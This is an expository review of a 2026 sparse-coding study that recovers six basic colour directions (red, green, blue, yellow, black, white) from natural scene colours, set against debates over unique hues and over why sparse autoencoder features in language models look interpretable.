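# Sparse coding of natural colours and the interpretability of sparse autoencoder features

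## Sparse coding, sparse autoencoders and the question between them

Sparse coding represents each data point as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a larger set, called the dictionary. An algorithm learns the dictionary from the data and finds the weights for each point by optimisation. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers proposed it to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. More recently, researchers have applied the idea to the internals of neural networks, mostly through the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a related method that needs less computation. An SAE splits a language model's internal numbers into thousands of features, many of which look like concepts a person would recognise, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences.

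Researchers dispute why SAE features look interpretable, and a result about colour suggests one answer. In March 2026 Belsten, Frady and Olshausen fitted sparse coding to the colours of natural scenes and got six directions that match red, green, blue, yellow, black and white, with codes that never use two opposite colours at once. If the statistics of the data can produce categories that people already had names for, perhaps something similar happens inside an SAE. The colour study doesn't include any claims about neural networks, so comparing its result with SAEs requires separate literatures.

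### The objective

Let $x$ be one data point (the pixel values of an image patch, for instance), $d_1, d_2, \dots$ the dictionary vectors and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ the weights. Sparse coding minimises

$$E = \Big\| x - \sum_i a_i d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|.$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total size of the weights, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first holds the dictionary fixed and finds the weights that minimize the sum of the two terms for each data point, a step known as inference. It then adjusts the dictionary vectors to lower the average of this sum over many points. The algorithm must also limit the length of the vectors, because longer vectors would allow smaller weights without making the reconstruction less accurate.

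The penalty adds up the sizes of the weights, not their squares, so it favours using few active weights. The weight pairs (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same length as vectors, but the penalty is 1 for the first and 1.41 for the second. The penalty also favours some directions over others when a dataset has the same variance in all of them. If the data always sits at +1 or −1 along one axis, and along another sits at 0 in 99 cases out of 100 and at +10 or −10 in the remaining case, both axes have a variance of 1. But the average size of the weight is 1 on the first axis and only 0.1 on the second. The penalty therefore favours dictionary vectors that point in directions where the data is usually at zero but occasionally far from it.

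Such a direction is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values occur more often than in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of the same variance. This is usually measured by excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian and 97 for the rare axis in the example. If the data are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the objective has the same value for every set of perpendicular axes, so it can't be used to identify a particular set.

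In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field fitted 192 dictionary vectors to patches of 16 by 16 pixels, cut from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They used a logarithmic penalty for the main run, but penalising the sum of absolute weights gave similar results. Nearly all the vectors were small, localised, oriented patterns of light and dark, each confined to a range of spatial scales. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to similar patterns. The match was reasonable but inexact, since the learned patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for the cells.

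Principal components analysis, the standard method for finding directions of greatest variance, gives very different results on natural images. Its components spread over the whole patch. They also look the same for noise that has the spatial-frequency content of natural images but randomised phases, which destroy the edges. To check that their algorithm found structure present in the data, Olshausen and Field built artificial images from sparse combinations of known parts: single pixels, gratings, and overlapping striped blobs called Gabor functions. In all three tests the learned vectors matched the parts. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), dealt with dictionaries that have more vectors than the data has dimensions. The vectors in these dictionaries overlap, and inference uses only those needed for a given input, so the weights are no longer a linear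 function of the data.

### From image patches to language models

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, and at each layer it holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Sparse coding works on activations as well as on pixels. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied it to BERT, a 12-layer language model. Olshausen was a co-author, so the paper descends directly from the cortex work. They learned one dictionary for all the layers together, allowed no negative weights, and still found the weights by iterative optimisation. One vector represented "left" as a verb meaning "departed". Its weight at layer 4 was enough to distinguish the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 96.5%, about the same as a version of BERT fine-tuned to tag parts of speech. Another vector,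 which nobody had been looking for, responded to unit conversions, such as inches followed by centimetres in parentheses.

The superposition hypothesis soon gave such work a stronger rationale. It holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions, only a few of which are active at once. This would explain why single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The smallest case of superposition is an antipodal pair, in which two features share one dimension, one stored as the positive direction and the other as the negative. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that as the two features become rarer, a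 readout that cuts off negative values recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

Cammarata disputes the hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, blaming the apparent muddle in InceptionV1, an early image model, on faults of architecture and weak tools. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. If that is right, an SAE has far less to untangle, though the figure depends on what counts as one job.

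In 2022 Sharkey and colleagues at the company Conjecture tried a much simpler tool than iterative sparse coding. They generated artificial activations from twice as many known directions as dimensions, then trained a one-layer network to reconstruct the activations under a sparsity penalty. The network recovered the known directions across a fairly broad range of penalties, which slightly surprised the team. Results on activations from a small language model differed enough from the artificial case that they wanted more experiments before drawing conclusions.

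That one-layer network is the SAE. In the form Bricken and colleagues used, it computes

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here $x$ is an activation, $W_e$ is a matrix, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights $f_i(x)$ correspond to the $a_i$ above, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises $\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$ plus the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. A feature is one hidden unit together with its dictionary vector $d_i$.

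The objective is nearly the same as in 1996, with two differences. The data are activations, so any sparse structure in them has already passed through a network. The encoder also produces all the weights for each data point in one pass, using a matrix product, a bias and a threshold, instead of searching for them. Bricken and colleagues chose the single pass partly because they had 8 billion activations to train on. They also worried that iterative methods might be too strong and recover features that the network could never extract with its own simple layers.

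Their model had a single layer with 512 neurons, and their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. SAE research has continued, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 includes a new variant. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), however, the company's interpretability team now puts less weight on decomposing models into components and more on safety work with an effect within 6 to 18 months.

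### How a feature gets its score

Reading features by hand is slow. The annotator for *Towards Monosemanticity* examined 162 of the thousands of features and neurons. Most claims about the typical feature therefore rest on an auto-interpretability score, which measures how well a written description of a feature predicts where the feature is active.

One language model, the explainer, sees snippets of text in which the feature fires and writes a description. In the set-up of *Group-SAE* (2024), for example, it sees ten snippets that activate the feature and ten random ones, each 32 tokens long. A language model then acts as scorer, with the description in hand and text it has not seen before. There are three common tests:

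- In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the feature is at each token. Bricken and colleagues took 60 snippets of nine tokens, which makes 540 predictions per feature, and computed the rank correlation between predicted and true activations.
- In detection, the scorer says which whole passages activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens fit the description.

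The score depends on the whole procedure, not only on the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that larger models reach higher scores on average from the same descriptions. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) calls the procedure an indirect measurement because choices made while generating the description can change the result.

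### Three explanations

The most ambitious account of a feature with a clear description and a high score is that the network learned the concept and the SAE recovered it. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) present this account as a chain of theorems in *From superposition to sparse codes*. In their account, the world varies in many sparse ways (an elephant is in the picture or it is not), and a network trained to classify well must represent those variables linearly. Because there are more variables than dimensions, their representations overlap. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries, gives the conditions under which sparse coding can separate them. As an illustration, they show that an image network's activation for an elephant with a pink ball is close to the sum of its activations for each alone. The theorems need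 the strong premises that the path from concepts to activations loses no information, that every concept matters for the task, and that training reaches the best possible solution.

Another explanation is that the sparseness is already in the text. Arabic script, for example, is rare and differs sharply from the text around it before any network processes it. Bricken and colleagues raise the possibility that their own features are correlations in the dataset, projected into a different space. Compressed sensing makes this worry more serious because its guarantees also cover random projections, so a map that has learned nothing can preserve sparse structure well enough for recovery.

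Their main reply is that the rest of the model uses the features. The SAE has no access to the model's later steps, yet removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. This is good evidence that the model uses that feature's direction, but weaker evidence about where the sparseness came from, since a network could well use structure that was already in the text. To address that question, they used a control with shuffled weights, and could not interpret its features except those for single tokens.

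The deflationary account is that the method and the scoring would make features look interpretable in any case. Sparse inference yields sparse weights from almost any dictionary. In the 1996 experiment, the weights had a kurtosis of 20 after training, but random, untrained vectors already gave 7.0. When a unit fires on few tokens, the explainer has only a short list in which to find a common pattern. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that a small scorer trained without any descriptions reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with them. This casts doubt on the absolute level of a score but leaves open whether published rankings of features are wrong. Shi and colleagues found that SAEs whose directions barely move from a random start come close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

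These accounts can all be partly true of the same dictionary. The colour explanation requires only that the data has heavy tails and that the penalty picks them out, so the tails could come from learned concepts, sparse text or both. It conflicts most with the deflationary account, in which the shape of the data hardly matters.

### What the colour explanation needs

The colour result can explain why SAE features are interpretable only if five things that are true of colours and sparse coding are also true of activations and SAEs.

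1. The activations must have a few strongly heavy-tailed directions, standing out from the rest. Mild heavy tails everywhere would give the penalty little reason to settle on one set of directions over another.
2. The method must find those directions repeatedly. If a new random start gives a different dictionary, the data did not determine the features.
3. The codes must keep opposites apart, as the colour codes do with red and green. Two features on the same line should never be active for the same data point.
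4. There must be an independent human standard to match. People named the unique hues (red, green, blue and yellow, the hues traditionally held to appear unmixed) long before anyone fitted a dictionary to them, whereas the description of an SAE feature comes from looking at the feature.
5. The effect must disappear when the structure does. Data with the same variances and correlations but no heavy tails should give features that no longer look like concepts. Principal components of natural images fail a test of this kind, since they come out the same after the edges are gone.

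## What sparse coding finds in the colours of natural scenes

The human eye measures colour with three types of cone cell, which respond mainly to long, medium and short wavelengths (the L, M and S cones), so three numbers describe the colour at each point of a scene. In *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026) fitted dictionaries of four to eight vectors to these triples. Because the data had only three dimensions, they could plot the whole distribution and compare it with what the algorithm found, which nobody can do for the activations of a language model.

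### The images

The researchers pooled 503 images from five public collections. Two supply calibrated cone values. The other three are hyperspectral, meaning the camera recorded light intensity at many wavelengths for every pixel. The researchers used these spectra to compute how strongly each type of cone would respond. The smallest collection has twelve foliage scenes that Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao (1998) photographed in the United States and Australia for *Statistics of cone responses to natural images*. Altogether there were 225,958,904 simulated responses.

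The researchers removed every image that contained man-made objects. People choose the colours of paint, clothes and signs, so these images could have introduced human colour preferences into the data and made the result circular. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out a similar bias from photographers' choice of subjects.

They also left out one large collection of simulated cone images because its principal-component statistics differed substantially from those of the others, a difference they say deserves more study. Until someone explains it, agreement among the five collections is weaker evidence than it looks, because they excluded one that disagreed.

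Cones level off in bright light, so the researchers passed the absorbed light through a saturating function:

$$r = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{v}{\langle v \rangle}\right).$$

Here $v$ is the light that one type of cone absorbs at a pixel, and $\langle v \rangle$ is the average for that type over the whole image. Dividing by the average cancels much of the colour cast of the lighting, roughly as the eye does when it adapts. It also makes every colour relative to its own image, so a leaf of average colour in a forest scene comes out grey. The Japanese collection came with a similar transformation already applied.

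### Principal components and whitening

Principal components analysis of the cone responses gives three perpendicular axes. The first, L+M+S, adds up the responses of all three cone types and runs from dark to light. The second, 2S−(L+M), compares the short-wavelength cones with the other two types, and the third, L−M, compares those two types with each other. Cells in the retina and in the relay station between the eye and the cortex compare cones in nearly the same two ways, so vision scientists call the second and third axes cone-opponent.

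The axes don't match the unique hues, which are the red, green, blue and yellow that people pick as unmixed. Red lies close to one end of the L−M axis, but the other three usually fall between the axes.

Ruderman and colleagues had found the same three axes in 1998. To test how much the axes depend on natural spectra, they replaced those spectra with random ones in which each wavelength varied independently. They got roughly the same axes, because the cones' sensitivities overlap. The main difference was that the spread along the light-dark axis was about five times the spread along the blue-yellow axis in natural scenes, but nearly equal to it with random spectra.

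Principal components are also opponent for a geometric reason. When the first axis gives all three cones the same sign, any axis perpendicular to it must mix signs, so the later components will be opponent almost regardless of what the images contain. *Color opponency is an efficient representation of spectral properties in natural scenes* (Lee, Wachtler and Sejnowski, 2002) treats this as a shortcoming of principal component analysis.

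In the 2026 data, the variance along the light-dark axis is more than ten times that along 2S−(L+M), which in turn exceeds the variance along L−M by an even larger factor. Belsten and colleagues therefore whitened the data, dividing the values along each axis by their standard deviation, which makes departures from a Gaussian easier to see. They conjecture that the brain does something similar, since neurons adjust their gain to fill their output range and people are much more sensitive to small changes in colour than in lightness.

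Whitening gives every direction the same variance and removes correlations, so any preference sparse coding then shows for one direction must come from the shape of the distribution. The cone-opponent axes also stop mattering, because rotating the data and the dictionary together doesn't change the value of the sparse coding objective.

### Heavy tails in two directions

The whitened colours are far from Gaussian. Their excess kurtosis is −0.6 on the light-dark axis, 4.3 on 2S−(L+M) and 27.0 on L−M. The same pattern appears in each collection, though to very different degrees:

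| Collection | Images | L+M+S | 2S−(L+M) | L−M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto (Japan) | 62 | −0.88 | 6.66 | 23.39 |
| Barcelona (Spain) | 237 | −0.60 | 4.19 | 27.04 |
| Ruderman and colleagues (US, Australia) | 12 | −0.36 | 1.49 | 4.31 |
| NTIRE 2022 (Israel) | 165 | −0.52 | 2.80 | 25.21 |
| Foster and Reeves (Portugal) | 27 | −0.66 | 3.83 | 20.44 |
| All together | 503 | −0.60 | 4.30 | 27.03 |

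Most pixels are close to grey, as older studies had reported. But strongly saturated colours, though rare, are much more common than they would be in a Gaussian distribution with the same variance. The saturating function probably doesn't cause these heavy tails, since it spreads each cone's responses more evenly and should make tails lighter. It may well explain the slightly negative figure for lightness. The tails also don't point along the directions of the individual cones, which they might if the cones had produced them.

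The pooled figures are almost identical to those for Barcelona, probably because that collection contributes a large share of the pixels. The separate rows are therefore better evidence than the total that heavy tails are a general property of natural scenes. The twelve foliage scenes are the exception, with a figure for L−M about a sixth of the pooled one. When Ruderman and colleagues plotted these data on a logarithmic scale, the distributions looked nearly Gaussian and symmetrical. They had avoided blue sky and had fewer than 200,000 pixels. Belsten and colleagues point out that samples of tens of thousands of pixels are too small to capture the tails.

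They hypothesise that the tails come from objects with a strong, uniform colour, such as flowers, fruit, foliage and sky. They haven't tested this, which would require dividing the images into objects. Pooling the images could also contribute, because mixing very colourful images with drab ones gives heavy tails even if each image is Gaussian. That would fit the low figures for twelve rather similar scenes.

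The tails also differ between opposite directions. Extreme values are more common on the positive (reddish) side of L−M than on the negative side, and more common on the negative (yellowish) side of 2S−(L+M) than on the positive. The researchers measure hue as an angle from the positive L−M direction in the plane of the two colour axes. The tails are heavy near 0° and 260° but about Gaussian or lighter near 135°.

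If a dictionary vector's weight can be positive or negative, the same vector must represent two opposite directions symmetrically, which fits this distribution poorly. The researchers therefore allowed only non-negative weights.

### Dictionaries of four to eight vectors

Apart from the ban on negative weights, the researchers minimised essentially the same objective $E$ as in the previous section, with every dictionary vector held to length 1. Geometrically, the weights describe a path from the average colour to the colour being encoded, along the dictionary vectors, and their sum is the length of the path. Learning places the vectors so that the average path is short. Heavy tails matter because the path to a distant point can be kept short only if some vector points almost straight at it.

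The researchers set $\lambda$ to keep the reconstruction error fixed at roughly 1% of the variance, and found that higher or lower settings did not significantly change the vectors.

Reaching every point in three dimensions with nonnegative weights requires at least four vectors. When there are four, one points towards red and one towards yellow-green, which are roughly the two directions with the heaviest tails. The other two point towards black and white but lean towards blue, because otherwise no vector would cover the blue side of the colour plane.

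A fifth vector goes to blue. Black and white then straighten up towards the light-dark axis, while red and yellow-green stay where they were.

The sixth vector is green. Adding it moves the yellow-green vector towards yellow and the blue vector towards the centre of blue, and black and white now lie almost exactly on the light-dark axis. With six vectors, the set matches the unique hues plus black and white.

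With seven vectors, black splits into a brown and a dark blue or purple, and yellow and blue move slightly towards white. Adding an eighth vector gives a violet or purple, and the dark blue one turns back into black. The largest dictionary therefore contains the six colours of the six-vector dictionary plus brown and violet.

As the dictionary grows, most vectors remain, and new ones divide regions that a single vector used to cover. The researchers compare this to how languages acquire colour words, where a language with one word for both green and blue may later use a separate word for each.

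The match at six goes beyond the names of the colours. As in human judgements, the green, blue and yellow vectors lie between the cone-opponent axes, and red and green aren't exactly opposite each other. The weights for red and blue also respond to a wider range of hues than those for green and yellow, which agrees with an earlier experiment in which people rated how much of each hue they saw in a colour. However, the comparison is qualitative, and measuring the angle between each learned direction and the average human setting would be more informative.

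### Why six

The objective does not favour a dictionary of six vectors. Adding a vector never raises the lowest reachable value of $E$, because the extra vector can be left unused. Belsten and colleagues single out the six-vector dictionary because it agrees with the unique hues and because its weights form three mutually exclusive pairs. Red and green are never active for the same colour, nor are blue and yellow, nor black and white, since using both would lengthen the walk. Each pair lies on one axis of a three-dimensional space, as in the traditional description of colour experience.

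Dictionaries with four, five or seven vectors don't have this property. With four there are no exclusive pairs, and with five the only pair is black and white. With seven, white excludes both black and brown. The researchers add that six vectors needn't have formed three pairs. They could have been three hues plus white, black and brown, in which case white would have had two opposites.

That is true of colour distributions in general, but three pairs may not need heavy tails. If the whitened colours were Gaussian, the best six vectors would probably be three pairs of opposites along perpendicular axes, because that arrangement spreads them most evenly. But whitened Gaussian data have no preferred axes, so a new run could give orange and teal as easily as red and green. Heavy tails would then explain the directions of the pairs, but perhaps not why the vectors form pairs. Fitting six vectors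 to Gaussian data would show whether the pairs need heavy tails.

The researchers compared the six learned directions with two other sets. One set follows the cone-opponent axes, and the other uses teal, lime, orange and purple, which people can also use to describe colours and which critics of the unique hues have proposed as alternatives. Both sets include black and white, so only the four hues differ. Over a range of values of $\lambda$, the learned set had a smaller reconstruction error and a smaller total weight than either of the other sets.

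The researchers then rotated each set around the light-dark axis and computed $E$ at every angle. $E$ was lowest for the learned set at zero rotation, and neither of the other two sets reached a value that low at any angle.

These tests are less demanding than they sound, because training had already adjusted the learned vectors, but not their rivals, to minimise $E$ on these images. If the algorithm worked, the learned set had to have a lower $E$ than small rotations of itself, and a fixed set was unlikely to do better. The tests confirm that the algorithm converged to a good solution and that $E$ depends on hue. They don't show that the human hues are efficient, because those hues weren't compared. One could test that by calculating $E$ for the directions that people choose as pure red, green, blue and yellow and comparing it with the minimum.

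Fitting six vectors to each collection separately gives better evidence. The same general arrangement appeared in all five collections, including the foliage scenes, which have much lighter tails.

### Earlier studies of colour patches

Researchers had been looking for efficient codes for natural colour since the 1990s, usually with independent component analysis (ICA), which is closely related to sparse coding. Standard ICA finds as many directions as the data has dimensions, chosen to make the weights as statistically independent as possible. The weights can be negative.

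Lee, Wachtler and Sejnowski, in *Color Opponency Constitutes A Sparse Representation*, applied sparse coding to patches of 7 by 7 pixels from eight images taken around Bristol. Each pixel has three cone values, so each patch is a list of 147 numbers. Some of the 147 resulting patterns were edges between light and dark. Most of the coloured ones varied between two opposed colours, such as light blue and dark yellow, or blue and orange. None followed the pure L−M axis.

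The algorithm didn't force the weights to be sparse, yet their average kurtosis was 19.7, compared with 6.6 for principal components. The exception was a green pattern that was active almost all the time, probably because nearly every patch contained some green. Dividing by the average of each image removed much of this constant green in the 2026 study, which may be one reason green could appear there as a sparse direction.

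In their 2002 paper, Lee and colleagues asked whether colour opponency comes from the overlap between the cones' sensitivities or from the spectra of natural scenes. They repeated the analysis with imaginary cones whose sensitivities didn't overlap, and the patterns were just as opponent. The correlation between L and M signals was 0.99 for real cones and natural spectra, 0.94 without the overlap, and 0.91 with the overlap but random spectra. So either the overlap or the smoothness of natural spectra is enough to make the signals highly correlated, and opponent codes are efficient in both cases.

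None of this work produced the unique hues. Belsten and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is that patches mix spatial and colour statistics. A pattern fitted to patches has to account for edges and textures as well as colour, and its colours depend on what tends to appear side by side.

This can't be the whole reason, because one of the earlier studies also analysed single pixels. In *Chromatic structure of natural scenes*, Wachtler, Lee and Sejnowski (2001) ran ICA on the three cone values alone, using the same eight Bristol images. They found three vectors, none of them opponent, since all the cones in each had the same sign (for example, 0.38 for L, 0.53 for M and 0.33 for S). Wachtler and colleagues explain this by the low saturation of most natural colours, which stimulate all the cones at once.

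Several differences could account for the contrast with the 2026 result. Three vectors with signed weights can't represent six one-sided directions. The eight images, which had no fruit and few flowers, may also have lacked the rare saturated colours that make the tails heavy. Separating these explanations would require a nonnegative six-vector fit to the Bristol pixels.

How the images are processed also affects the preferred colour directions, even when the images themselves are the same. Kellner and Wachtler (2013), in *A distributed code for color in natural scenes*, used the same eight images but first imitated the retina by comparing each cone signal with its surroundings and putting increases and decreases into separate channels. The preferred colour directions became much more widely spread, and their unevenness fell from 25.58 to 16.65 on a measure where 0 means perfectly even. When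 Kellner and Wachtler instead whitened the patches across both space and colour, unevenness rose to 32.11 and the preferences clustered in one region.

### What the researchers chose

The six colours therefore depend on several decisions that the images did not determine. The data have three dimensions because human eyes have three types of cone. A species with different cones would produce different data from the same scenes, and the researchers propose repeating the analysis for other animals. Six well-separated vectors also cover a three-dimensional space fairly evenly, whereas even several thousand could not do so in the activation space of a large language model.

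Treating pixels separately removes all spatial information, so shuffling the processed pixels of all 503 images together would give the same dictionary. Each colour counts in proportion to the area it covers, so a large patch of sky outweighs many small flowers, and the mix of scenes affects the result. The researchers say the lean towards blue and yellow in their data could reflect how much foliage and sky the photographs contain.

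Whitening matters even more. In the foliage scenes of Ruderman and colleagues, differences along L−M make up only about 0.04% of the total variance on a logarithmic scale. Without whitening, a dictionary could leave out the difference between red and green and still reach 99% accuracy. After whitening, this direction counts as much as lightness, and it has by far the heaviest tails. The colour result therefore depends on the plausible conjecture that the brain rescales its signals in a similar way.

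The rule against negative weights has some support in the data, since the tails are lopsided. Without it, though, a single vector could represent both red and green, with a positive weight for one and a negative weight for the other, and there would be no separate units to exclude each other. SAEs with a ReLU follow the same rule, and in both methods someone has to choose the size of the dictionary.

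Given these choices, the images determine where the vectors point. The algorithm had no built-in categories for red or yellow, and after whitening only the shape of the distribution could favour one hue over another. This result is substantial, but narrower than the claim that nature contains exactly six basic colours.

### A basis or a set of categories

Belsten and colleagues stress that the six vectors form a basis rather than a set of categories. Every colour is described as a combination of the vectors, so an orange gets some weight on red and some on yellow, and a slightly redder orange gets slightly different weights. This keeps all or nearly all of the differences between colours that would be lost by putting them under one label. A colour that lies exactly along one vector needs only that vector, which corresponds to the old idea that the unique hues look unmixed.

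If the penalty is so strong that each colour can use only one vector, sparse coding becomes a form of clustering. In 2001 Yendrikhovskij applied clustering to the pixels of natural images and reported groups that matched common colour names, but later studies struggled to replicate this. Belsten and colleagues doubt that clustering suits such data. Their plots show one dense centre near grey with tails of different lengths, and no separate clumps.

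The same distinction applies to SAE features. A feature's description usually names a category, such as Arabic script, but its activity varies in degree.

The weights also violate one of the model's assumptions. Sparse coding can be read as a theory of how the data arose, in which each colour is the sum of random contributions from independent sources. But when the researchers inferred the weights for 10,000 randomly chosen colours, they found that the weights were clearly dependent. If red is active, green is certain to be zero. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest building the exclusion into a future version of the model. For now, the six vectors describe natural colours compactly, but that is no reason to believe that six independent causes produced those colours.

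## What people judge: unmixed hues and readable features

In the late 19th century the physiologist Ewald Hering proposed, mainly from introspection, that red, green, blue and yellow are the elements of colour appearance and form two opposed pairs. Belsten and colleagues may have explained a basic fact about human vision if Hering was right, but vision scientists dispute whether these four hues are special. Researchers who study SAEs have a different problem, because they usually have no predefined list of concepts that the features should match.

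### Measuring how a colour looks

The simplest method is to ask people to pick out a unique hue. *Unique Hues* defines unique blue as a blue that is neither reddish like mauve nor greenish like turquoise. In hue scaling, observers instead rate how much red, yellow, green and blue each of a series of colours contains, so an orange might get 60% red and 40% yellow. Belsten and colleagues used hue-scaling results when they compared how widely their four colour weights respond.

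The best-known support for Hering comes from hue cancellation, which Hurvich and Jameson introduced in the 1950s. For example, an observer adds green light to an orange light until no redness is left and the mixture looks yellow. People find this easy and need similar amounts of green. However, the observer has to recognise a light that is neither reddish nor greenish, so the experiment relies on the judgement it seems to explain. Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson (2022) make this point in *Hering's opponent-colors theory fails a key test in a non-Western culture*, following earlier critics.

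### Are the four hues special?

Bosten and Boehm (2014), in *Empirical evidence for unique hues?*, had one group of observers do hue scaling in the usual way, rating the proportions of red, yellow, blue and green in colours, while another group rated the proportions of teal, purple, orange and lime. The results were largely equivalent, although the second group should have struggled if the first four hues are elements and the others are mixtures. In a second experiment, they added intermediate hues to the colour words in the instructions, and the hues that people picked as unique shifted significantly.

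Other experiments support the same conclusion. Bosten and Lawrance-Owen (2014), in *No difference in variability of unique hue selections and binary hue selections*, reasoned that people should set pure hues more precisely than mixed ones, but their 50 subjects didn't. Logvinenko and Geithner, in *Unique hues as revealed by unique-hue selecting versus partial hue-matching*, had 173 inexperienced observers select every coloured paper whose hue looked unique. Only 55 selected exactly four, and the others selected anything from none to nine. The choice also depends on the other colours shown. In *Variation of Saturation Across Hue Affects Unique and Typical Hue Choices* (2019), people's choices for all four hues moved towards the more saturated samples.

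These findings could still be compatible with a faint natural preference that language and schooling sharpen. Conway and colleagues therefore studied the Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon, who don't grow up learning that these four colours are primary and have no agreed word for yellow. They showed 58 Tsimane' speakers and 21 English speakers an array of reds, oranges, yellows, browns and greens, and asked them to pick the chip that was neither red nor green. English speakers consistently chose yellow, while the Tsimane' choices covered much more of the array. Tsimane' who also spoke Spanish, which has a word for yellow, chose much as the others did.

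The researchers conclude that the special status of the four hues comes from Western culture. One of their checks weakens this conclusion a little, because the Tsimane' also varied more than English speakers when they picked the best example of red and of green. They have words for both colours, so part of the scatter may come from the task.

The main evidence on the other side comes from brain recordings. In *A neural signature of the unique hues* (Forder, Bosten and colleagues, 2017), 23 observers first chose their own four unique and four intermediate hues from a ring of 100 coloured segments. They then viewed these hues one at a time while scalp electrodes recorded the brain's response. A component that peaks about 230 milliseconds after the colour appears came earlier for the unique hues than for the intermediate ones (p = 0.004), after correcting for where each hue lies in colour space.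 Two earlier components showed no such difference.

The timing suggests a late stage of processing, which researchers have linked to memory and language, among other things. All 23 observers were native English speakers. Forder and colleagues doubt that colour words explain the effect, since orange and purple also have common names, but Conway and colleagues think naming conventions could be enough to explain it. Forder and colleagues suggest repeating the recordings with infants, or with speakers of languages that divide colours differently, to help settle this. It is still unclear where the brain represents colour appearance, and Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance*, describe the mechanisms as not fully understood.

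The behavioural evidence for a special status is weak, then, and the neural evidence rests largely on one experiment.

### Other explanations from the physical world

Sparse coding isn't the only attempt to derive the four hues from the environment. Philipona and O'Regan (2006), in *Color naming, unique hues, and hue cancellation predicted from singularities*, started from the way surfaces reflect light. Let $u$ be the three cone responses to the light that falls on a surface and $v$ the three responses to the light it reflects. For natural lighting, they found, a single 3 by 3 matrix $A$ for each surface gives a close approximation:

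$$v \approx A u.$$

For most surfaces the matrix has three directions along which it only rescales the light. A surface is "singular" if it reflects very little along one or two of these directions, so that the reflected light varies in fewer ways than the incoming light. A strongly coloured red surface is a typical example. Philipona and O'Regan found that the most singular colour chips are the ones that people in many languages most often name, and that singularities also predict the unique hues. Names and unique hues are different standards, but Witzel, Cinotti and O'Regan (2015) note in *What determines the relationship between color naming, unique hues, and sensory singularities* that the best examples of red, yellow, green and blue roughly correspond to the unique hues.

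Johnson and Wright, in *Reply to Philipona and O'Regan*, objected that the empirical meaning of the mathematics was unclear, that the index of singularity was faulty, and that the comparison with naming data lacked quantitative analysis. Philipona and O'Regan (2008), in *Reply to Johnson and Wright*, rejected these criticisms.

Belsten and colleagues suggest that the singular surfaces may be related to the heavy tails in their data, but the two explanations make different predictions. A surface's singularity doesn't depend on how common that surface is, whereas a sparse dictionary depends on how often each colour occurs. Fitting separate dictionaries to the colours of deserts, forests and coral reefs would therefore test the sparse-coding explanation much more severely than the singularity explanation.

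A third account, Yendrikhovskij's clustering of natural pixels, also depends on how often colours occur, but it aims to explain colour names, not unmixed hues. Yendrikhovskij used a colour space designed so that equal distances look like equal differences to people. The measurements therefore already reflected some human judgement, which makes a match with human categories less surprising. Later researchers struggled to replicate that match, so the account currently has little support.

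### If the unique hues aren't special

If Hering was wrong, the heavy tails and the directions that sparse coding finds would remain, since neither depends on how people name colours. The study would no longer explain a structure built into vision, though it might explain why a culture came to treat red, green, yellow and blue as basic. Forder and colleagues say that daylight could explain unique blue and yellow, but that environmental theories had no good explanation for red and green. The strongest tail in the new data points towards red, so natural scene statistics may fill part of that gap. But if the names come from culture, the theory also has to explain why the Tsimane', who live surrounded by natural colours, don't single out yellow.

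An accidental match is probably less unlikely than Belsten and colleagues suggest. They call it highly unlikely, given all the ways of arranging six vectors in three dimensions. But if black and white lie on the light-dark axis and the other four vectors are spread evenly around the hue circle, only one angle is free, and about half of all possible angles put those four closer to red, yellow, green and blue than to orange, lime, teal and purple. The real vectors are unevenly spaced, which makes an accident less likely. However, the researchers kept the comparison qualitative because unique-hue settings vary considerably between people and the angles depend on how one scales the axes. A match on such a loose comparison can't confirm the model very strongly.

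### Scores for sparse features

With SAEs, researchers have mostly compared one method of finding directions with another. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) did this for Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 150 directions from each of five sources: an SAE, the model's own coordinate axes, random directions, principal components and independent components. GPT-4 explained each direction, and GPT-3.5 scored the explanation in a simulation test on ten new fragments of text, half of them chosen because the direction was highly active there.

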